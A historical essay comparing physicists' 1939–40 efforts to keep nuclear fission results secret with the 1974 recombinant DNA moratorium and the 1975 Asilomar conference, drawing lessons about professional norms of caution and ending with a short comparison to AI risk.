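In early 1939, a few physicists tried to persuade colleagues in four countries to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. They had no rules or means of enforcement to rely on, and by mid-April they had failed. A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. The two attempts had similar plans and involved several of the same people, so comparing them gives some idea of what a norm of caution needs in a profession.

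### What there was to hide

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the effect in Germany in December 1938. If the splitting nucleus also released neutrons, these could split more nuclei, which would release more neutrons in turn, producing a chain reaction.

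Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there are more than a million billion billion. Some neutrons always escape, and some nuclei absorb them without splitting, so each fission must release well over one neutron to bring *k* up to 1. Each fission releases about 2.5 on average, but at the start of 1939 nobody had shown that fission released any neutrons.

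### Szilard's early warnings

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea and persuaded the government to keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes the secrecy as an attempt to control how others used the work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives a different explanation in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. He told Grace that military and technical officials had to examine a secret weapons patent closely, and that Szilard hoped they would then fund his research, but they did not.

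In 1935, Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and considered secrecy alien to science. Szilard had expected this response, writing that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

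The sceptics had reason to doubt Szilard, because the mechanisms he then had in mind could not have worked and no experiment supported them. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and in 1935 his colleagues had little way to tell whether this idea was crankish or visionary.

### Columbia, January to March 1939

The first recorded decision to keep fission quiet may have been made without Szilard's influence. On the night of 25 January 1939, John Dunning and two colleagues at Columbia University in New York detected the energy that fission releases. Two days later, Dunning wrote in his laboratory notebook that only the immediate group knew and that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of the international implications. The entry, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), predates Szilard's approach to Columbia's leading nuclear physicist,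 Enrico Fermi, by several days. The agreement is the closest thing in this history to a spontaneous norm, but it came too late to matter because Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington. Newspapers carried the story on 28 January.

Szilard, by now in New York without a job, asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the work should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled going with Rabi to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought both he and Fermi were trying to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something unproven, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking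 precautions. Members of a profession can therefore agree that they should be careful and still disagree about what being careful requires.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. They had been in contact since at least 1937, when Joliot wrote to offer him the use of a new high-voltage machine in Paris. Szilard explained that a chain reaction might lead to very dangerous bombs, and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and ask British and French colleagues to do the same. He said he would cable if they decided anything, and called the letter "merely a precaution".

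Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, thought Szilard had written on his own initiative. When no cable came, they assumed he had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

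The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's group confirmed them in a separate experiment. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to delay them. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and that he would accept the majority's wish. He had the journal hold the papers. Bostrom and his co-authors later recommended this kind of deference as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

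The agreement not to publish lasted until news of the French paper arrived. Fermi then thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy too, because the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

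### A plan that protected credit

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to build an agreement among laboratories. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was certain no harm would follow. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

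The plan dealt with two of the objections to secrecy that follow from Robert Merton's account of science. A journal's record of when a paper arrived would protect the author's claim to priority, and colleagues in the cooperating laboratories could still check the work. The plan did not help younger physicists much, since an unpublished paper does little for someone looking for a job. Szilard later suggested extra pay for physicists who were not yet well known and withheld their papers.

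The plan quickly won support from Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate also joined. He edited the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

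Much of this support was conditional. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, warned the British physicist Paul Dirac that the Americans' interests might suffer if they withheld their results while others published. By early April, French consent was the main thing missing.

### Why the French team published

The French replied on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because Science Service, an American news agency, had already told the press about neutrons that Richard Roberts had observed at the Carnegie Institution. This was a misunderstanding, since Roberts had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the difference and asked again. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing immediately.

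Weart compiled a longer list of reasons, partly from team members' recollections years later. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. The team found it hard to believe that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact, and if others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that privately circulated manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. As far as they knew, the proposal's backers were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, whom they felt no obligation to follow. They might have taken it more seriously from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

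Joliot himself gave a shorter explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that his only reasons were the articles in journals and newspapers in several countries that had already explained the energy fission might release. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question.

Joliot's letter suggests an assurance game, in which he would have held back if he could have counted on the others to do the same. But if credit and funding mattered as much as his colleagues recalled, publishing may have been his best choice whatever the others did, and reassurance would not have been enough. The letter has the advantage of having been written at the time. However, Joliot was explaining his refusal to the man he had refused, so he may not have mentioned funding even if it influenced him.

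Mistakes about who knew what damaged the effort at secrecy as much as self-interest did. According to Szilard's reminiscences, Pegram's eventual decision to publish rested on a false premise. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results. He concluded that they were already common knowledge, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. Members of any pact to keep results secret can see leaks but not the papers that others have held back, so they will tend to think the pact is failing even when most of them are keeping to it.

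Szilard also faced disapproval from peers who were ready to enforce the existing norm of openness. Rabi warned him that everyone else in the Columbia group opposed withholding the results, and that his position there would become impossible if he kept insisting on it.

### What publication set off

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French team's estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. They put it at about 3.5, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The effect on governments was almost immediate:

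- In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April and moved to secure the country's uranium. Two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office about a possible explosive.
- In Britain, the physicist George Thomson alerted the government. By 26 April, a minister was asking colleagues to obtain as much Belgian uranium as possible.
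- In the Soviet Union, the French results may have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium.

Grace concluded in a longer study of Szilard that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, according to *New report*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. "Weapons programmes" is rather strong, because the work that began that spring was mostly research into whether a reactor or a bomb was possible. Secrecy might not have delayed that research for long. Badash and colleagues found that American newspapers discussed uranium explosives throughout the spring. In June, the German physicist Siegfried Flügge openly published a calculation of how violently a large mass of uranium would explode.

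The same month, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs, because he did not want to draw attention to the subject. He went ahead once he had convinced himself that ordinary uranium would almost certainly not explode. Like Dunning, he became worried without any prompting from Szilard, as far as the record shows. But no agreement on publication was in force, so he made the decision based entirely on his own estimate of the danger.

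### Why secrecy held in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but papers continued to appear in the neutral United States. Szilard had told Joliot in July 1939 that he still hoped for "a second line of defense" if more dangerous questions arose, as they did in 1940.

Szilard started by withholding his own work. In February, he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. This was partly a bargaining move, because he wanted the government to pay for experiments. He arranged with Albert Einstein to tell officials that the paper would appear unless they took an interest. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

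The government would not impose secrecy. In April 1940, at a meeting of the uranium committee that President Roosevelt had set up, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

That spring, Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result suggested that carbon would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since the previous year and asked for secrecy, and Fermi again complied.

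In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner agreed to delay. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with fission. When only a small circle shares a secret, people outside it get no warning and may publish the next part without realising that it matters.

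The letter brought protests from as far away as Britain and strengthened the position of Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Szilard and Wigner had won Breit over in long conversations. Unlike Szilard, he had an official role, since the National Academy of Sciences had recently elected him and given him a seat in its National Research Council. In the spring of 1940, he proposed that the council form a censorship committee. The council set up a Reference Committee to cover every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

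According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the American bomb project, an editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit. Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee and then told the editor the outcome. Harmless papers were published, and a limited number of physicists could read the rest. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. No law required anyone to take part. Within a few weeks, and a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the subcommittee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

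Credit was protected in much the same way as in Weisskopf's cable, but now a respected institution was making the request, and it asked editors as well as authors. In 1939, any one laboratory could end the agreement by publishing. Now a physicist who disagreed, or who had never heard of the danger, still needed an editor's agreement to publish. The committee could also reassure authors that their rivals faced the same restriction.

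Events in Europe helped at least as much. German troops were defeating France while the editors were deciding. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

### Did secrecy slow the German project?

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war by correcting a German mistake. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured neutron absorption in graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never obtained enough of it.

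More recent work makes this much less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. In December 1939, Werner Heisenberg had assumed that carbon's neutron absorption was 3 millibarns (a higher figure means that a material captures more neutrons). Anderson and Fermi measured the same value in April 1940, so publishing their result would have given the Germans a number they were already using.

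Bothe and Jensen got 7.5, just below 7.8, the value at which a carbon reactor would stop working according to an earlier German calculation. The main problem was that their graphite contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite in Fermi's experiments. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months, but Germany lacked the raw material for purer graphite. Graphite of the necessary quality came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and German industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans also had trouble until they found an exceptionally pure supply in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Even then, their test assembly of May 1942 reached a *k* of only 0.995.

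A published American value might still have led Bothe to suspect impurities sooner, since it was less than half his own. But Park and colleagues argue that shortages and wartime priorities put a graphite reactor out of Germany's reach in 1942 anyway. Grace similarly concluded in the longer study that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

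The case for withholding the plutonium results is somewhat stronger, since Turner had explained why a reactor would matter to a bomb-maker. According to a review in Inference, Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California sent the *Physical Review* two letters after discovering plutonium in December 1940, and the details stayed out of print until after the war. But a published Berkeley letter of June 1940 had already disclosed the first step. American physicists certainly kept a secret, but there is much less evidence that keeping it changed the outcome.

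### Where this norm came from

Szilard and a few friends cultivated the norm. Smyth credited the early efforts to a small group of foreign-born physicists and thought their American-born colleagues were too unused to military applications of science to see what needed doing. Dunning and Peierls developed similar worries on their own, but neither man's caution spread. The norm failed as a private request from people of low standing, and took hold only once a committee and the journals backed it and physicists faced a common enemy.

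These arrived within weeks of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the countries already at war, publication stopped in September 1939 without Breit's committee, so war alone could be enough. American physicists went on publishing for months after that, which suggests that in a neutral country the fighting in Europe was not enough until Breit gave them a procedure to follow. Weart emphasises that the physicists ran the scheme without the government, which is broadly right, although Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's uranium committee, also sat on Breit's subcommittee.

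We also cannot tell whether the norm would have outlasted the emergency. Wellerstein traces a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from self-censorship by individuals to censorship through the journals, then to secrecy run by the civilian government and finally by the army. The people who built the early system expected it to be temporary, and Szilard and Teller later argued for openness. By the end of the war, most American physicists were doing some kind of war work, and few papers were left for the committee to judge.

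Secrecy was also a limited kind of caution. Unlike AI developers who have withheld models for fear of what the public might do with them, these physicists mainly wanted to keep knowledge from one enemy. They gave up credit, at least for a time, but their own side's research continued. Szilard was trying to speed it up, and was looking for money to buy graphite in the same months that he was asking colleagues not to publish. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone at the American Physical Society's April 1939 meeting raising a moral objection to building a nuclear weapon.

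## The pause on recombinant DNA research and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment until they knew more about the dangers. This went further than the physicists' decision to withhold their papers on fission in 1940, since the physicists continued their experiments. No law required anyone to agree, and the biologists had no enemy to keep the results from. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory stopped. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, set conditions for resuming the work.

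Some of the biologists had the physicists in mind. Victor Weisskopf, who had cabled the secrecy plan to the French team in 1939, was by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was a friend of David Baltimore, a virologist who helped organise both the pause and the conference. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes Baltimore as saying that the physicists had set a very good example of scientific responsibility, though a notably unsuccessful one.

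### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They start with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves a short single strand at each cut end. Any two pieces cut with EcoRI have matching ends and will stick together, even if one came from a frog and the other from a bacterium. A second enzyme then seals the join. One of the pieces is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers can put the combined ring into a bacterium, which passes on the foreign gene when it divides and can have 100 billion descendants within a day.

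Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. SV40, a monkey virus, causes tumours in hamsters, and biologists worried that *E. coli* carrying its genes might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. They also imagined gut bacteria that made botulinum toxin or resisted antibiotics. Nobody had evidence of any such harm. Several million people had received early batches of polio vaccine that contained SV40, and by 1973 the limited data showed no sign of extra cancer among them.

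### A planned experiment in 1971

Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University as a graduate student in December 1970. Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Mertz planned to do the reverse, putting SV40 genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them. In June 1971, she described the plan at a summer course on handling animal cells at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, one of her teachers, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to tell him not to do the experiment.

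Berg at first thought the objection outrageous, but when he asked colleagues about the experiment, most were critical of it. Baltimore spent an evening discussing it with him and advised against it, because they thought the probability of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. Berg dropped the plan before the end of the year. In an old interview replayed on the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he said he would have taken the risk if he had been the only one exposed, but he doubted that he had the right to take it for the people who worked around him.

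Mertz has given two accounts of her part. In a 1977 interview she said she had decided within about a week to give up the experiment. She was upset at losing a good thesis project, but did not want to be responsible for the danger even if its probability was only one in 10^30. In the 2025 podcast she recalled being a "lowly grad student" and said the decision was above her pay grade. The earlier account is probably more reliable, since she gave it only six years after the event. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, also concludes that she told Berg she would not continue. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join DNA with EcoRI and used it to make the SV40 plasmids she had originally wanted. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them instead.

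Pollack's objection succeeded because Berg's colleagues agreed with it, which is how a norm of caution is supposed to work. But some scientists at the time also criticized colleagues for being careful. In August 1971, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, hesitated to share some hybrid viruses that he considered hazardous. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him and threatened to complain to *Science*, the head of the NIH and Congress. Lewis sent the samples the next month. He later persuaded the NIH to share such viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, but a number of those who signed broke it. In 1973, two other biologists deleted a sentence about possible hazards from a paper after a journal reviewer told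 them to, calling the sentence ridiculous because they had no information about any danger.

Berg and others held a first meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 to discuss the safety of work with tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale argued that the lives a cure for cancer would save might justify even five or ten deaths. Watson objected that the dead might have nothing to do with the research. Berg told the meeting that doing nothing would be playing "Russian roulette" with the health of people who relied on scientists' judgment. Around that time he had his own laboratory staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had already infected them, apparently without making them ill.

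### From a show of hands to a moratorium

The wider alarm began in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described an experiment with Stanley Cohen of Stanford that joined two plasmids using the enzyme EcoRI and grew the result in *E. coli*. Somebody in the audience exclaimed that researchers could now combine any DNA. That afternoon, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, two researchers from Cambridge, asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the discussion took about half an hour the next morning. The participants voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and, by a smaller majority, to publish it. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, since he later directed the NIH when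 it issued its rules on this research, but he worked from tape recordings and archives as well as memory.

The academy turned to Berg, who invited six scientists to MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter appeared in July under the names of Berg and ten others, including Watson, Boyer and Cohen. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

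- giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, that their strain did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viruses.

In the letter, the group asked scientists only to think carefully before doing a third type of experiment, inserting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. Baltimore later explained that this was partly tactical. The group expected people to accept the first two restrictions without much thought, but the case for a third was vaguer and might have lost them support.

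Grace reports that everyone observed the moratorium, despite widespread disagreement with it. She relies mainly on accounts that Berg and Maxine Singer, one of the Gordon Conference chairs, wrote 20 or more years later, and both had reason to remember the moratorium as a success. Better evidence comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had not signed the letter. A month after it appeared, he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his ongoing experiments of the first type.

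Laboratories could easily have violated the moratorium in secret, since by then the technique needed no special equipment. But they would have gained little credit, because publishing the results would have revealed the violation. The moratorium also covered only a few kinds of experiment, and laboratories were giving up about seven months' work, since the letter proposed a conference early the following year to decide what to do next. Their compliance is impressive given that there was no penalty for refusing, but it does not show that they would have accepted a long or open-ended halt.

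### The conference of February 1975

About 150 scientists, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States, came to Asilomar, along with 16 journalists. Baltimore opened the meeting by warning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The disagreements started on the second day, when a working group proposed a detailed classification of experiments by hazard. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, called for ending the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of the working group had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience.

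Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged colleagues to add biological containment to the usual physical barriers by breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Several participants stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning. Berg later said this changed many people's minds, because it turned an argument about restrictions into a scientific problem they could work on.

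The final statement matched the strength of the containment to the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host organisms |
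| High | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste |

The participants also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with any containment then available. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reprints part of the statement, which called for stricter standards at the start, to be revised as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed. This may have made the rules easier to accept, because researchers could expect the restrictions to loosen if no harm appeared.

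The organisers expected to lose a vote and had planned to avoid one by presenting the statement as their own. Brenner asked for a show of hands anyway, and only four or five people opposed the final version, Watson and Cohen among them. Cohen thought the consensus was false. He said that people with other views were afraid to express them, which he had never seen at a scientific meeting. If he was right, the vote overstated how many participants were convinced, but the fear suggests that by 1975 scientists faced their colleagues' disapproval for opposing restrictions, whereas in 1971 Lewis had faced it for holding back viruses.

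### How far the caution was spontaneous

Pollack, Ziff and Sedat spoke up because of what they had heard at a course and a conference. Nobody had assigned them to look for hazards. Attendees at the Gordon Conference voted for its letter within a day of Boyer's talk. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique years ahead or prepared a campaign about it. She concludes that informal social mechanisms were overwhelmingly responsible for the pause.

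But the participants had spent several years around people who wanted scientists to worry about such things. In 1969, Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard had isolated a single gene and called a press conference to warn that governments might misuse the work. Beckwith belonged to Science for the People, a group of scientists active against the Vietnam War. As a student at MIT, Mertz had taken a course with Ethan Signer, another activist biologist, on the social dangers of manipulating genes. Baltimore had joined a one-day stoppage at MIT against university involvement in the war. Around 1970, he decided that any time he put into politics should be within biology, where he might have some effect.

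Bioethicists had also approached two of the organisers directly. In 1970, Singer and her husband, a lawyer interested in bioethics, invited Berg to dinner with Leon Kass, who was writing about the social consequences of the new biology. Kass followed up with a letter that recommended, among other things, writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems. Singer did so three years later, though it is unclear whether Kass's advice influenced her. Berg said he had been unpersuaded and had thought many of the fears were red herrings.

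Legal pressure came later, on the last evening at Asilomar, when Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a place on the programme, explained what could happen to scientists if their organisms hurt anyone. He mentioned that Department of Labor inspectors might have authority over their laboratories. Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched", and he considered the session the turning point of the meeting. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who favoured caution, was disturbed that the audience seemed more worried about lawsuits than about giving somebody cancer. Many participants also wanted to prevent legislation, and Brenner repeatedly warned them that the government would step in if they did nothing. Boyer thought this motive made the whole exercise self-serving.

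The order of events helps separate these influences. Dworkin spoke seven months after the moratorium began in July 1974, so he cannot have caused it, and I know of no bill on this research before the moratorium.

The first Senate hearing on the subject in Peterson's chronology took place in April 1975. The activism did come first, and it had made biologists more willing to listen. But activists worried mostly about eugenics and weapons, while the moratorium dealt with laboratory accidents. The first alarm was therefore largely spontaneous. Berg's committee then deliberately built the moratorium on it, and the threat of lawsuits and legislation helped shape the later rules.

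Pollack doubted that he had shown any special virtue. He didn't need the technique for his own research, so he could worry about it "without threatening my own career". He thought that if he had been using it, he would probably have explained the danger away, because "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work. Berg and Watson noticed that scientists at Asilomar saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. A field may therefore depend on warnings from people who understand the work but have nothing to gain from it. Berg and Mertz are partial exceptions because they gave up their own experiment, but only after someone else had objected.

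### Credit, patents and Genentech

Berg's laboratory lost credit by halting its work with a tumour virus. In 1973, his student John Morrow joined Boyer and Cohen in putting frog DNA into bacteria. Frog DNA raised fewer safety concerns than the virus. Berg learned of the work only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost priority in cloning genes. Yi argues that the halt had unintentionally left an opening for Boyer and Cohen. Robert Merton's account of scientific rewards would predict this kind of loss.

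Money soon became involved. In May 1974, Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, read a newspaper article about the frog experiment. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure in June, about a month before the moratorium letter appeared with his and Boyer's names on it. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the moratorium and shortly before the legal deadline. The letter asked scientists to defer experiments and did not mention patents, so the application broke no promise. But some Stanford biochemists feared that colleagues would question the university's motives if it sought to patent the technique while telling others to slow down. Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded the company Genentech in April 1976.

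### Compliance with the later guidelines

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. When the committee circulated a draft of permanent guidelines that summer, 49 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a letter complaining that it weakened what participants had agreed at Asilomar. Nobody required them to ask for stricter rules, so some researchers had evidently adopted the norm as their own. The NIH issued the guidelines in mid-1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Baltimore estimated that the agency then provided more than 90 percent of the money for such research, so most academic biologists had little choice but to comply.

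Companies without NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines. Grace found that they apparently always followed them, but she relied on interviews with Berg and Baltimore some 40 years later. Berg said the companies complied because their laboratories were in the middle of towns, where neighbours would have picketed them, and because they could afford secure buildings. He also said that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who could use the technique, which would have made the rules easy to follow. The NIH set up a formal scheme for voluntary compliance only in 1980.

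Yi describes a breach of the NIH rules at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently because he did not know the difference. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the material for about another month. It eventually destroyed the clones. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

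The guidelines were strictest for natural DNA from animals, which might contain unknown viral genes, so Boyer arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene for Genentech. This complied with the rules and was probably safer, but it was also a way to win the race without waiting for a high-security laboratory.

The UCSF case suggests that researchers became less careful once there was a valuable prize to win, even though they could now lose their funding for a breach. It does not contradict Grace's claim about companies, and it has no bearing on whether laboratories observed the moratorium three years earlier. The violation was discovered because the university investigated rumours, and there is no record of a similar investigation into compliance with the moratorium.

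### A hazard that never appeared

Grace concludes that the dangers the biologists set out to avert were close to nonexistent. In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Bacteria turned out to take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. The NIH began relaxing its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1980 it allowed most experiments with minimal containment.

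Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. Berg admitted that the organisers had overestimated the risk, but thought caution was sensible when they had no data. The organisers had never claimed that disaster was likely. According to Berg, members of his committee privately believed that the experiments carried little or no risk, but none could say that the risk was zero.

There was so little danger that we cannot tell from Asilomar whether this kind of caution works against a serious threat. The weakened bacteria would have given less protection than their designers thought. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that supposedly disabled strains could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*. The more certain benefit was better everyday lab practice. Before Asilomar, many biochemists sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth and poured them down the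 sink, which horrified colleagues who had worked with dangerous microbes.

### Did scientists keep the question too narrow?

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or the use of the technique in weapons. In a 1982 history, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky criticised these exclusions and the neglect of commercial uses. He also pointed out that most participants came from fields that would benefit from the research, and that nobody represented environmental interests. In his view, the organisers feared that they would lose control of the issue if the process were more open. They had considered inviting Signer, but dropped the idea after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should direct research. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss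 the letter.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, went further and called both halves of the supposed Asilomar bargain a myth, namely that scientists accepted restrictions and that they kept the right to govern themselves. She argued that scientists under competitive pressure cannot judge their own work dispassionately, and that officials dismantled the controls within about five years without adequate knowledge of the hazards. She added that scientists were not governing themselves, because their government and corporate sponsors shaped what they studied. In 2015, when biologists were proposing Asilomar as a model for gene editing, Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study science and society, objected that Asilomar had let experts decide in advance which concerns counted as risks.

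The organisers replied that they had narrowed the agenda deliberately. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that there had been too little time and that the other applications were still speculative, whereas biologists were already planning the experiments under discussion. Baltimore said that he and his colleagues felt unqualified to answer moral questions for everyone else. He did raise the issue of weapons, in a letter to an American arms control official a few months later.

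This is a reasonable defence of leaving out human genetic engineering, which was years away. It is less convincing on commerce, because Stanford had applied for its patent three months earlier and Berg knew about it. Berg and Baltimore also believed that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. If they were right, the narrow focus that critics object to made agreement possible, and a profession may find it easier to form a norm about accidents than about what others will do with its discoveries.

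### Comparison with AI

Grace studied Asilomar for lessons on preparing for advanced AI. She found that in both cases the risks were new and hard to assess, and a serious mistake might be too damaging to learn from. But there were two large differences. Eminent biologists led the effort at Asilomar, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that people could already do, while most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least 15 years away. Both differences have since shrunk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, now campaign about AI risk, and many of the systems that worry people already exist.

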